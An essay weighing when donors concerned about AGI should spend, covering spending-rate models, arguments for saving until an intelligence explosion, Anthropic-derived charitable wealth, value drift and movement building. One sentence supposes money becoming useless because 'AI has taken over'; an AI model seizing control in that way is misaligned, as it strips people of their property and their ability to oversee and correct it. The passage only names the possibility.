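A fund that needs 70 years to reach 100 million dollars will be too late if AGI arrives in the 2030s and settles the long-term future. Donors who expect this still have to decide how much to spend before AGI and how much while it is arriving. The general savings formula helps them little because it assumes influence falls at a steady rate, whereas AGI would arrive once, on a date nobody knows in advance.

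Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled this case in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They concluded that funders of work on AI risk should together spend at least 5 per cent of their money each year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. They estimated that these funders were then spending at most 3 per cent.

### How the 2022 model works

The model has one funder, who controls all the money available for AI risk, about $4 billion. Each year the funder can save money or spend it on research or influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems. Influence is control over how companies develop AGI, through personal connections or laws.

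Both build up over time. With the numbers that Cook and Corlouer chose, research follows

yearly change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 0.03 × existing research

With an exponent of 0.3, spending the same money faster buys less research. If we measure spending in millions of dollars, 10 million in a single year buys 10^0.3, or about 2 units of research. One million a year for ten years buys 10 units, though a little of that research goes out of date. Influence loses its value much faster, halving in less than three years, partly because the companies that listen to the funder may fall behind others. Influence also gets more expensive as more groups compete for it. In the model, a dollar bought 60 per cent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and it will eventually buy 2 per cent as much as in 2015.

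Research and influence together make up preparedness, S. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (S − S₀)))

S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and k sets how steep the curve is. If S₀ is 5 and k is 1, going from 1 to 2 units of preparedness raises the chance of success from 1.8 to 4.7 per cent. Going from 4.5 to 5.5 raises it from 38 to 62 per cent, a gain eight times as large. Going from 8 to 9 adds only 3 percentage points, about the same as going from 1 to 2.

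A computer then searches for the spending plan with the best overall chance of success. It weights each year by the probability that AGI arrives then, and takes off 2 per cent a year for other disasters. Cook and Corlouer report roughly these yearly rates for the years up to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Even chance of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
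| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

(For a hard problem and a later date, they give slightly different figures in different places, from 5 to 9 per cent.)

An earlier AGI date always calls for faster spending. A harder problem also calls for faster spending when AGI is near, since savings have no time to grow. But when AGI is decades away, a harder problem calls for slower spending, because a small sum now would achieve little, while a larger sum later might reach the point where each extra dollar does much more.

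The model can also include a "fire alarm", a late warning that AGI is about to arrive, after which the funder can quickly spend part of the remaining money. A warning that lets the funder spend 10 per cent of that money over six months raises the expected chance of success by about a third. More surprisingly, it also means the funder does best by spending faster before the warning. This may be because last-minute work achieves most when earlier work has already brought the field close to the steep part of the curve.

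### How far to trust the percentages

The model's user has to supply about 40 numbers. Cook chose the ones behind these results, and says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each and "sometimes no more". Some were soon out of date. He assumed that effective altruists' money was growing by 20 per cent a year. That was based on a total of 32 billion dollars, of which 17 billion belonged to the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. Without his fortune, growth since 2015 was closer to 7 per cent a year. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate in the model, though not to 3 per cent.

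Cook and Corlouer think the most serious omission from their model is research that the funder doesn't pay for. If companies and universities do most of the work on safety, it hardly matters when the funder spends. They also assume that spending can't delay AGI, and their model doesn't directly include the effect of better AI on the speed of safety research.

In the model, getting the spending rate somewhat wrong does limited damage, since the best plan is generally only 5 to 15 per cent better than spending just what the money earns each year. The amount of money makes a larger difference. With ten times as much, the expected chance of success roughly doubles, from 32 to 67 per cent, and the funder should spend a larger share each year. With a tenth as much, the chance falls to 9 per cent and the funder should save more at first. The effect of having more money matters more now that AI companies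 have made many potential donors rich.

### What leftover money is worth

Michael Dickens used a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* and got much lower rates. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will be enough. If they have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, people survive, and the donors get a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining money. If they haven't, everyone dies and the benefit is zero.

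If there is an even chance of AGI by 2050, the donors should spend about 3 per cent a year in the decades around that date. If the median date is ten years away, they should spend 5 per cent a year, then 1 or 2 per cent if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median date is a hundred years away, they should spend nothing for the first fifty years.

Most of the gap between the two models probably comes from how they value leftover money. Cook and Corlouer give it no value. Dickens did the same in an earlier draft, and donors in that version spent a much larger share of their money each decade, in some cases all of it. Unlike Cook and Corlouer, Dickens also lets donors turn any sum into research immediately, so they lose less by waiting.

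To see how leftover money changes the answer, suppose that spending a fifth of a fund before AGI gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and spending all of it gives a 60 per cent chance. Count survival as worth 1. If nothing else matters, the donors should spend everything. But if the other four fifths could add 0.3 to the value of a future in which people survive, then

Keeping four fifths: 0.5 × (1 + 0.3) = 0.65

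Spending everything: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Keeping the money is better whenever it could add more than 0.2, or a fifth of the value of survival. That is a lot for any fund to add. Dickens's formula gives leftover money a high value because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Taken literally, the formula makes surviving with an empty fund worse than extinction, so spending everything could never be right. Dickens calls it a toy model and trusts its direction more than its percentages, which seems right. Both models support spending faster when AGI is closer, but neither can show whether money will still be useful once AGI is here.

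### The case for holding the money

MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson think money may be most useful during the intelligence explosion. In Forethought's 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, which discusses early-stage research, they argue that donors should spend most philanthropic money then rather than earlier.

Part of their case is financial. They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow enormously, plausibly by 10 to 100 times, because asset prices don't seem to reflect it. Over four years, that would be a return of 78 to 216 per cent a year. Suppose there's a 30 per cent chance that the money will be useless by then, perhaps because AI has taken over or governments no longer respect property. A tenfold return still leaves an expected 7 dollars for each dollar saved, so a dollar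 spent during the explosion would only have to do a seventh as much good as a dollar spent today for saving to break even. At an ordinary return of 5 per cent a year, a dollar saved would become an expected 85 cents, and each dollar spent later would have to do about 18 per cent more good than one spent today.

A reader of a reply to the podcast objected that anyone who could earn such returns while controlling the risk should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. By November 2026, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so its price already reflected much optimism. Another hundredfold rise would take it to $150 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Donors hoping for the top of MacAskill and Davidson's range would need to invest in smaller companies or make riskier bets.

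Their other main argument is that much would still be undecided after the first AGI appeared, and donors could then expand research much faster than they can today. A charity with twenty good researchers can't hire two thousand more in a year, because finding, training and managing people takes time. If AI could fully replace human labour, the charity could pay to run two thousand AI researchers instead. MacAskill and Davidson suggest directing them to defences against biological attacks, computer security and the study of how AI systems work inside. The AI researchers could also work on neglected subjects that need little more than thought, such as population ethics. Prices would change quickly as intellectual work became cheap, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions might find what MacAskill and Davidson call "crazy philanthropic bargains".

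They also have doubts about waiting. New donors might fund the best projects first, too much money might attract grifters or distort a field, and a richer world might offer fewer good uses for charity. MacAskill also worries that learning to give away large sums well may require doing a series of real projects, which AI labour could not speed up. A donor who saved until the explosion would then start learning just when mistakes would do the most harm. AI labour also isn't a full substitute for people yet, as Epoch AI's test showed.

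### The reply from Manifund

A draft by MacAskill estimates that a large donor might want to give away 5 per cent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, according to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (August 2026), published by Manifund. Manifund, a platform that connects donors with new projects, thinks the figure should be 30 to 50 per cent. For a budget of 10 billion dollars, MacAskill's figure comes to 500 million dollars and Manifund's to between 3 and 5 billion.

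If spending is spread evenly from August 2026 and growth is ignored, MacAskill's figure comes to about 1.5 per cent of the remaining money a year, and Manifund's to between 10 and 18 per cent. MacAskill would therefore have large donors spend more slowly than in Dickens's model, while Manifund's range falls within Cook and Corlouer's.

Manifund's main objection to waiting is that other donors' money will grow too. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion already own shares in AI companies, and many have promised to give but can't yet sell. In Manifund's example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year would supply half of all the funding. If the donor waits for that money to grow to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others are about to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's share will be about 1 per cent.

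If a donor's effect depends on their share of the funding, waiting is better only if a given share achieves enough extra later:

50% ÷ 1% = 50 times as much

The tenfold return does not affect this number, because without it the donor would have 1 billion out of 100 billion, which is also 1 per cent. A donor's share increases only if they invest better than the other donors do. If the donor's money grew tenfold while everyone else's doubled, the donor would supply 10 billion out of 200 billion, or 5 per cent, and a given share would have to achieve 10 times as much.

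The figure of 50 therefore depends on the 100 billion a year. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, quotes a lower estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who thinks the leading American AI companies could add at least 37 billion dollars a year in intended giving. Much of that may go to global health, animal welfare or local charities. In the next table, everyone's money grows at the same rate, as Manifund assumes.

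| Others' yearly giving in the same field, at today's prices | Donor's share after waiting | How much more a given share must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (Manifund's example) | 1% | 50 times |
| $37 billion (all of Ransohoff's estimate) | 2.7% | 18.5 times |
| $3.7 billion (a tenth of her estimate) | 27% | 1.85 times |

The calculation also assumes that a field with 500 times as much money achieves no more in total unless its opportunities improve. AI labour might make that false by letting donors spend far more before they run out of good projects. If the good done in a year instead rises with the square root of total spending, in billions of dollars, the gift now adds √2 − √1 = 0.41, and the larger gift later adds √1,000 − √990 = 0.16. Later spending would then have to be only about 2.6 times as useful to justify waiting, even in Manifund's example. So Manifund is right that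 new money weakens the case for waiting, but a multiple of 50 is close to the top of a wide range.

MacAskill's view of the future can make such multiples plausible. In the reply, posted on a discussion forum, Carol N (2026) points out that MacAskill thinks some good futures are far better than others. He expects a surviving civilisation to achieve only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds at most 0.1 per cent of the best possible future, whereas making a surviving civilisation achieve one percentage point more adds nearly 1 per cent. Donors may see how to do the latter only once the explosion is under way.

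Zvi Mowshowitz thinks waiting to spend is badly wrong. In a passage quoted under Carol N's post, he argues that by then people will either have lost already or be winning and have plenty of money, and that "the points of highest leverage will be gone". His argument is strongest if the outcome depends mainly on how the first very capable systems turn out, and weaker if people will still be deciding for years afterward how to govern those systems and who should own what.

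### Spending that makes later spending better

The two sides disagree less than you would expect from their figures of 5 and 50 per cent. Manifund quotes MacAskill as dividing a donor's options into ordinary grants, investment, and spending now that will let the donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks the last option will often look best. Manifund agrees, but says most ordinary grants already help donors in this way. A new organisation needs years to work out what to do and to earn people's trust, donors learn from seeing which grants succeed, and a researcher who joins the field in 2027 may be supervising AI researchers in 2029.

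MacAskill thinks donors might be able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on good opportunities today. Manifund replies that politics alone could absorb far more, since it expected spending of 20 billion dollars on the 2026 American elections. It also suggests giving 100 million dollars to its own regranting programme, in which people it selects hand out the money. Manifund would benefit from donors giving sooner, though its arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

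Some work has to start early, however much money is available. The commenter Denkenberger mentions growing crops under nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories, both of which would make people safer if AI brought a war or a pandemic closer. A harvest takes a season even if an AI plans it. MacAskill's worry that some learning can't be sped up is a reason to fund such projects now.

### The money from Anthropic

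The wave of new giving that Manifund predicted became easier to measure in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out where the charitable money would come from and when people could use it.

| Source | Rough value | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at the price on 23 November | No timetable yet |
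| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $76 billion at 95 dollars a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledge of 80 per cent of their shares | $112 billion at 83 dollars a share | Restrictions last up to a year, with some shares free after about six months |

The first two sources were together worth about 156 billion dollars at 95 dollars a share. Four days later the price had fallen to 87.64 dollars, and the same shares were worth 144 billion. Each ten-dollar change in the price changes their value by about 16 billion, twice what the foundation Coefficient Giving has directed to charities since 2014.

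Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, which would end in mid-May 2027, though they could sell sooner depending on when the company reports its results. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably also arrive in 2027. Employees who put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which they later recommend grants to charities, don't have to pay anything out in a given year. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending such sums well is hard and "not an automatic step". The historian Benjamin Soskis added that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes.

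A large part of the money may also have nothing to do with the long-term future. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional charities and payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose out to AI. So we can't infer the 100 billion a year in Manifund's example from the value of the shares. But the new money seems to have changed one large donor's plans already. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in July that the organization wanted to spend faster, partly because it expected more funding from others.

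### When donors own the companies

Most of this wealth rises and falls with a few AI companies, and that makes saving riskier than an average return suggests. Suppose AI shares are equally likely to rise tenfold or to halve. Their average return is 5.25 times the original investment. But if nearly all the other donors in a field own the same shares, a donor who holds them will supply the same share of its funding whatever happens. A donor who holds cash will supply a tenth of their former share after a boom and twice as much after a slump:

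AI shares: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 1) = 1

Cash: (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 2) = 1.05

Cash does slightly more good, despite a far lower return. The result reverses if donations matter most during a boom. If a given fraction of the funding does three times as much good in a boom, AI shares score (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 1) = 2 and cash scores (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 2) = 1.15. A donor who expects fast progress to bring the greatest danger therefore has a reason to own AI shares, while one who fears a slump that leaves safety groups without funds has a reason to sell some. The collapse of FTX was an example of such a slump, since more than half the wealth in Cook's estimate belonged to one man.

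Owning the shares may also affect what donors believe. Someone with $10 million in Anthropic stock would lose $2 million if a new safety law cut the price by a fifth. The law might easily do more good than $2 million of grants, but the owner has a financial reason to doubt that. The owner also has a motive to believe that AI shares will rise tenfold and that keeping them is therefore right. MacAskill and Davidson's argument could still be correct, but many rich donors would be glad to hear it, so they should test it harder than an argument that would cost them money.

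The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who fund Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. Charities that hope for grants from the nonprofit would still benefit from a higher share price. Anthropic's own fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. The board may add another 2 per cent of Anthropic's shares to it each time Anthropic's value rises by half, so the fund's charitable budget can grow faster than the business. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so advocates of laws to slow AI down will need other donors.

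### Donors who change their minds

A donor who saves also has to stay willing to give. The pledge by Anthropic's co-founders is not legally binding, and the company's filing calls it a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. Within a month the pledge was worth $112 billion. A founder would gain more by revoking the pledge as its value rises.

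MacAskill and Davidson discuss ways for donors to bind their future selves. A donor could irrevocably give money to an independent foundation whose constitution specifies what the money is for. The foundation could still hold the money until the intelligence explosion, so the donor would give up control without spending early. The constitution would need enough flexibility to avoid repeating Farrer's mistake with the National Fund. A donor-advised fund offers weaker protection. Its owner can't take the money back, but can indefinitely put off using it. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor suggest that wealthy donors consider delegating much of their giving in any case.

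### Donors with less money

MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, probably because someone with 10 million dollars can give only to excellent projects, while a billionaire soon runs out of those and has to fund worse ones. In this debate, 10 million dollars counts as small. It would be 0.5 per cent of Manifund's 2 billion dollars of funding this year and 0.01 per cent of the 100 billion a year it expects.

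Small donors can also do things that large ones can't, according to *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 LessWrong post by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications. METR can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation without losing its independence. American law limits each person's gifts to a political candidate, so a hundred donors can together give a candidate far more than one rich donor can. Large funders often take three to six months to decide and find it easier to expand a proven organisation than to start one. A donor who pays for a new group's first year may therefore determine which groups large funders can choose from later.

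The post's author has "high confidence" that donors should give early but is less sure how much difference it makes, and offers no data on how earlier small grants turned out. New groups often fail, and money spent quickly buys less research. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent, 10 million dollars spread evenly over two years buys about 60 per cent more research than the same sum spent in one. But the advantage of being early is already shrinking, because at the start of December 2026 most Anthropic employees were less than six months from being able to sell shares.

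## Can concern for the future be passed on?

Later people will do good with a donor's money only if they know how to use it and care enough to try. The donor could therefore spend the 10 million dollars to prepare them, by paying for schools, research or a movement whose members will still care about the distant future when a crisis comes.

### Preparing people for problems nobody can foresee

One argument for this strategy is that it can help even when we don't know what threats later people will face. Someone who wanted to protect the future in 1920 could not have paid for research on engineered viruses, but could have helped educate the people who would face later threats. In *Living in the Hinge of History*, Crummett (2022) argues that good values and just societies make later people better able to respond to crises and more likely to choose to. He thinks promoting them may be the best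 contribution many of us can make, because work on AI or biotechnology can absorb only so much effort and not everyone has the talent for it.

Suppose later people have a 50 per cent chance of being able to stop some disaster and, if they are able, a 40 per cent chance of caring enough to make the necessary sacrifices. Their chance of stopping it is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. Raising the first chance by ten percentage points would make this 24 per cent, raising the second would make it 25, and raising both would make it 30. People who have the ability but lack goodwill can also do harm, since the education that trains vaccine researchers also trains people who could design a virus.

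The philosopher Peter Singer, in *The Hinge of History*, wants people to reduce the risk of extinction in ways that also help those alive now or soon. He thinks that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to move history in the right direction as almost anything else, and that if our time turns out not to be decisive, "it will have been a good thing to do anyway". That last point is hard to dispute, but his comparison leaves out how far each option would move history. By Greaves and MacAskill's rough figures, a dollar spent on AI safety saves 4,000 times as many lives as one spent on bednets. For Singer's advice to be best, their AI figure would have to be far too high, or education would have to improve later decisions enough to make up the difference.

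### Why a good argument may not move anyone

Few people deny that future generations matter, yet voters and governments give up little for them. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher calls this the "motivation problem" and argues in *What motivates us to care for the (distant) future* (2006) that the gap between accepting a principle and acting on it is wider here than elsewhere in ethics. People follow moral principles about conserving nature more readily when doing so takes little sacrifice, and further proof that future people matter would not reduce the sacrifice required.

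In *Essays on Longtermism*, collected by Greaves and colleagues, several philosophers refine the argument for caring about the future. Their work may influence readers who feel bound by any conclusion they accept, but hardly anyone else is waiting for a better decision theory before they act. Earlier reformers could appeal to sympathy as well as argument. Opponents of slavery could point to people who were suffering, and animal campaigners can show film from inside farms, but nobody can show footage of people suffering in a disaster in 2300. So concern for future people may not spread the way concern for other races and species did.

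Andina and Sacco (2023) argue in *Emotions for Future People* that our feelings towards future people are weak because we don't know who they will be and because they may be very unlike us. Like future people, characters in a novel don't exist, but readers know their names and troubles. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, a study in the journal *Emotion*, reports that people feel less distress about future suffering than about present suffering.

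Birnbacher therefore looks for indirect motives. One is a "chain of love", in which parents care about their children, who will care about theirs, so each generation looks after the next although nobody feels anything for people a thousand years away. Others are the wish to preserve things of lasting value and to belong to something larger than oneself. These motives give people more reason to prevent some dangers than others. Love for their grandchildren is reason enough to prevent a disaster that would kill those grandchildren, but it gives people much less reason to care which values an AI-run institution will enforce in the year 5000.

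Critics worry that people who care about the distant future will neglect people alive now. Syropoulos, Law and Young, in *Caring for Present and Future Generations Alike*, looked for this effect in a reanalysis of earlier data and five preregistered studies, with 4,032 participants in all. In one study, 693 people rated seven statements about the future on a scale from 0 to 100, for periods between 1,000 and 1,000,000 years ahead. The researchers classed the 154 who scored at least 75 throughout as longtermists. Participants also rated their moral concern for thirty kinds of people, animals and things, from 0 (none) to 3 (the most). Family and other members of their own group averaged 2.86, while technology and AI averaged 0.44.

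Across the studies, longtermists showed more concern than others for future people, and also for present-day outsiders and nature. These surveys show that the two kinds of concern often go together, but not that a book or a course could produce either. People who rate everything highly would also score well on both scales. In earlier research, 23.5 per cent of people qualified as longtermists, but they only had to move a slider, and Birnbacher's problem begins when caring about the future requires sacrifice.

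### Laws that outlast the concern behind them

A law can stay in force after most people have stopped thinking about it. In *How long do policy changes matter*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff describes how he traced more than 800 policies that American states had put to a close vote since 1900. Each vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, so luck largely decided the result, and the winning and losing policies should otherwise have been similar. A hundred years later, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed.

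Freitas-Groff thinks that winning a campaign for a new law probably adds at least a hundred years, on average, to the time the policy is in place, whereas charities that run such campaigns often assume that a victory brings the policy forward by about five years. Campaigners who lose do often try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that places where a vote on preserving land narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more such votes. Freitas-Groff also found that the effect of winning may be smaller for taxes and acts of Congress, because a weaker version of a failed proposal often passes later.

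Freitas-Groff argues that laws last because the public loses interest after the vote. He found no evidence that they last by changing people's minds or creating their own support. A donor who campaigns for a law can therefore affect what people do decades later without passing on any concern. But the law might not do much good by then, and Freitas-Groff notes that transformative AI could make it irrelevant while it is still in force. His best guess is that cultural changes don't last as well as policies, though he is very uncertain.

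### How values spread and change

In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder treats values as competing with one another. People copy neighbours who are successful or admired, and groups whose customs help them cooperate tend to grow at the expense of others. To shape the distant future, a new value has to survive this competition for a very long time. It must also be a value that competition would not eventually have produced anyway.

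One of his examples is Christianity, which the sociologist Rodney Stark estimates grew from about 1,000 people in the year 40 to 34 million in 350, or about 40 per cent a decade. Stark attributes some of this growth to Christians caring for one another during two great plagues, which helped more of them survive, and to their ban on killing baby girls, a common practice in the Roman world. Christian values spread partly because they helped the people who held them. Caring about people a thousand years from now has no such obvious advantage.

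Robin Hanson, whose argument Vallinder discusses, expects concern for the long-term future to become dominant eventually. As long-term planning becomes easier, people who plan further ahead should gain more influence over the future. If he is right, a donor who spreads this concern only makes its dominance arrive earlier. That could still be valuable, because a society that cared sooner would spend fewer years neglecting the risk of extinction.

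A movement can succeed and still lose its original aims. Christians once nursed plague victims, but their successors joined Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars. Singer observes that Marx never imagined a government ruling in his name would terrorise its people.

Knowledge can also get lost as people pass it on. Vallinder describes how explorers crossing Australia in 1860 ran out of food, and Aboriginal people gave them bread made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers later found the plant and baked bread from its ground seeds, but they didn't know the elaborate preparation that makes it safe and nourishing, and some of them starved. In an experiment he describes, ten successive groups of five people tried an unfamiliar task. Those who could learn from all five members of the previous group did much better than those who could learn from only one. A donor who wants knowledge to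 survive should therefore pay for many teachers instead of relying on one expert.

Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Can Deep Altruism Sustain Space Settlement*, compares projects that people have handed down over long periods. The descendants of Confucius have kept up their family tree for 2,500 years. Haqq-Misra finds few projects, if any, in which people have spent more than a thousand years building up knowledge to solve major problems, though the universities of Bologna and Oxford are close to that age.

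### How many committed people stay committed

Value drift is a gradual shift away from the original aims of a person, movement or institution. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018) looked at 38 altruists he knew and found about half had drifted within five years. Most of those he talked to had been very confident they would stay altruistic. Many drifted after starting a job, moving city, marrying or having children.

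Benjamin Todd gathered this and other evidence in *More empirical data on value drift* (2020). He usually counts people as dropouts if they have both left the effective altruism community and stopped doing the kinds of work it considers most useful.

| Group | People | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's acquaintances who gave about half their income, or did something equivalent | 16 | 5 years | 44% no longer did so, but only about 12% dropped out |
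| Savoie's acquaintances who gave about a tenth | 22 | 5 years | 64% no longer did so |
| Early team at the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 years | 18% dropped out; 12% became less involved |
| Everyone at a 2014 retreat | 69 | 6 years | 14% dropped out |
| Speakers at that retreat | 24 | 6 years | 4% dropped out |
| People who answered a community survey | About 1,500 | 4 years | About 40% dropped out |

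Todd concludes that people with friends and colleagues in the community are much less likely to leave. He estimates that 10 per cent of the most committed drop out or become less involved within five years, compared with 40 per cent of those who have pledged to give but are otherwise not very involved. He thinks about 70 per cent of the most committed will stay for their whole careers.

The samples are small, and for most of them Todd or his colleagues judged who had left. The survey figure comes from comparing the number of responses in two different years, so it also counts people who stayed but ignored the later survey as having left. Most members were under 35, and Todd warned, two years before FTX collapsed, that the community had not yet been through a major scandal.

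Newer data on less involved donors looks worse. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities for life. In 2014 it estimated that about 5 per cent dropped out each year, which would leave 77 per cent after five years. Its evaluation for 2023 and 2024 found that only about 30 per cent were recording donations after five years, though just 59 per cent had recorded any in their first year. Members don't have to report their giving, but surveys found little sign that most of those who don't are still donating. Giving What We Can's estimate of a pledge's value fell by about 35 per cent when it assumed that donations decline over time instead of staying level.

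Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people were leaving even faster than the organization had thought. But those who stayed gave more over time, and people who tried a temporary pledge before the lifetime one were much more likely to keep giving. A movement may therefore pass on more concern by recruiting slowly and testing people's commitment first.

### A movement compared with direct work

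Suppose the donor can spend 10 million dollars on direct work now or use it to recruit 1,000 people, each of whom gives 1,000 dollars a year to the same work. The movement gains new members at a yearly rate g and loses them at a yearly rate l. If A is the amount given in the first year, here 1 million dollars, the total after n years is

A × [(1 + g − l)^n − 1] ÷ (g − l)

A group that loses 13 per cent of its members each year loses half its original members in five years, roughly as Savoie's group did. The next table uses that loss rate and invented rates for the gains.

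| | Total after 5 years | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work now | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Movement gains 18%, loses 13% | $5.5 million | $33 million | $2.6 billion |
| Movement gains 8%, loses 13% | $4.5 million | $12.8 million | $19.9 million |
| Movement gains 3%, loses 13% | $4.1 million | $8.8 million | $10 million |

Direct work does more in the first five years in every case. After that, even a shrinking movement can overtake it. A movement that keeps shrinking gives A ÷ (l − g) in total, so the donor breaks even if it shrinks by 10 per cent a year. If nobody new joined, the original members would give only 7.7 million dollars in total.

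The 2.6 billion dollar figure assumes a century of steady growth, and movements usually slow down. According to the encyclopedia article *Giving What We Can*, the organisation had 264 members in 2012, 1,000 in 2015, 5,000 in 2020 and just over 10,000 in 2025. Its yearly growth fell from about 56 per cent to 38 per cent and then to 15 per cent. These totals may include people who no longer give. The table also assumes that nobody would have joined without the donor's money.

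Recruiting donors has paid off on average. Giving What We Can spent $2.3 million in 2025 and estimates that this produced $16 million worth of donations to effective charities, or about $7 for each dollar spent. That total includes some donations it still expects. Its estimate was $6 per dollar for 2023 and 2024, and $30 for the three years before that. An extra dollar of spending may produce less than the average. A commenter on the 2023–2024 evaluation used a ratio from another research group to estimate that an extra dollar produced only $1.06. The organisation replied that the true figure was probably much closer to its average.

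### If the decisive years come soon

In the table, the growing movement overtakes direct work in its ninth year, and the one that shrinks by 5 per cent a year overtakes it in its fourteenth. Suppose there is an even chance that nothing given after five years will matter, and otherwise the donor has twenty years. The growing movement then provides an average of (0.5 × 5.5) + (0.5 × 33), or about 19 million dollars of useful work, which is still more than direct work provides. The shrinking one provides less than 9 million on average, which is less than direct work. If the critical period will certainly end within five years, direct work is better than either movement.

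Schools and culture work even more slowly. A child who starts school at six in 2026 will turn eighteen in 2038. At its average growth rate, early Christianity would have gone from 1,000 people to only about 2,700 in thirty years. Singer's advice is therefore of little use if AI surpasses the best human researchers within the next few years and soon determines the long-term future.

In that case, concern for the future has to reach the people who will make the decisions, such as managers and researchers at AI companies and the officials who regulate those companies. They are far fewer than schoolchildren and already have the relevant jobs, but their employers have other aims. Todd found that people stay committed when their colleagues share their values. This is worrying here, because someone who joins an AI company to make it safer may gradually adopt their colleagues' outlook.

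The alternative is to rely less on people continuing to care. Birnbacher suggests that societies could bind themselves through institutions, and Freitas-Groff's results show that rules can last long after people lose interest in them. Individuals can bind themselves too. Savoie points out that someone who fears value drift should put money into a donor-advised fund instead of a savings account.

People could also try to pass their concern on to AI systems. *Ethical co-evolution*, an essay written for a competition about *Essays on Longtermism*, compares humanity to parents who leave their children a fortune and a plan for life but fail to give them good character. It proposes that very large numbers of people study different ethical theories and then judge moral cases, and that developers train AI on those judgements. The participants would also become wiser in the process.

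Developers can give every copy of an AI the same training, so values could spread far faster this way than through schools. But the proposal needs millions of willing participants, and the essay leaves most of the design for a later post. It also says that people can't make AI safe until they overcome their own vices. If that is true, there is little hope of making AI safe within a few years. And if the participants share a prejudice, the AI may learn it from them.

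### Leaving room for correction

Anyone who succeeds in spreading their values may make it harder for later people to correct those values. Vallinder expects people in future to find fault with some of our values, as we do with those of the past. He argues that societies improve largely by trying different things and copying what works, which is impossible if everyone already agrees. He cites MacAskill's observation that in early 2020 no country allowed researchers to test COVID-19 vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers. Whether or not such trials were a good idea, nobody could learn from a country that had tried them.

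Like MacAskill, Vallinder therefore favours making permanent only those features of society that prevent a worse lock-in and help good ideas spread, such as free speech and fairly free migration. A donor who follows this advice would teach people how to weigh evidence and why future generations matter, but wouldn't try to decide for them which causes to support.

However, other people may not hold back. Vallinder cites the political scientist Eric Kaufmann, who argues that groups such as the Amish and Haredi Jews are growing quickly because they have many children and keep most of them in the faith. A later assessment found that some of these groups may be growing more slowly. A movement that encourages its members to question everything will probably lose more of them than one that discourages doubt.

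Some of those people may have left for good reasons. Todd deliberately doesn't judge why people dropped out, so his figures could include someone who found a better cause. Suppose people who go on to do equally valuable work elsewhere account for 5 percentage points of the 13 per cent who leave the movement each year. The real loss is then 8 per cent, which matches the 8 per cent the movement gains each year, so it holds steady instead of shrinking. Over a century, its present and former members would give 100 million dollars instead of 19.9 million. To know which figure is closer to the truth, the donor would have to ask people why they left and what they did next.

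## Which tasks must be done now, and which can wait?

The donor and the researcher can each choose different times for different tasks. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate and a philosophical puzzle that nobody needs to solve this century need different timing.

Ord's 2014 essay *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* examines this question. His main reason for waiting is that we can't foresee distant dangers well. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. By the end it may be clear that another danger was worse, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that laws mattered more than research. She would have wasted part of her career even though her decision wasn't foolish, and someone who started later could have chosen more useful work.

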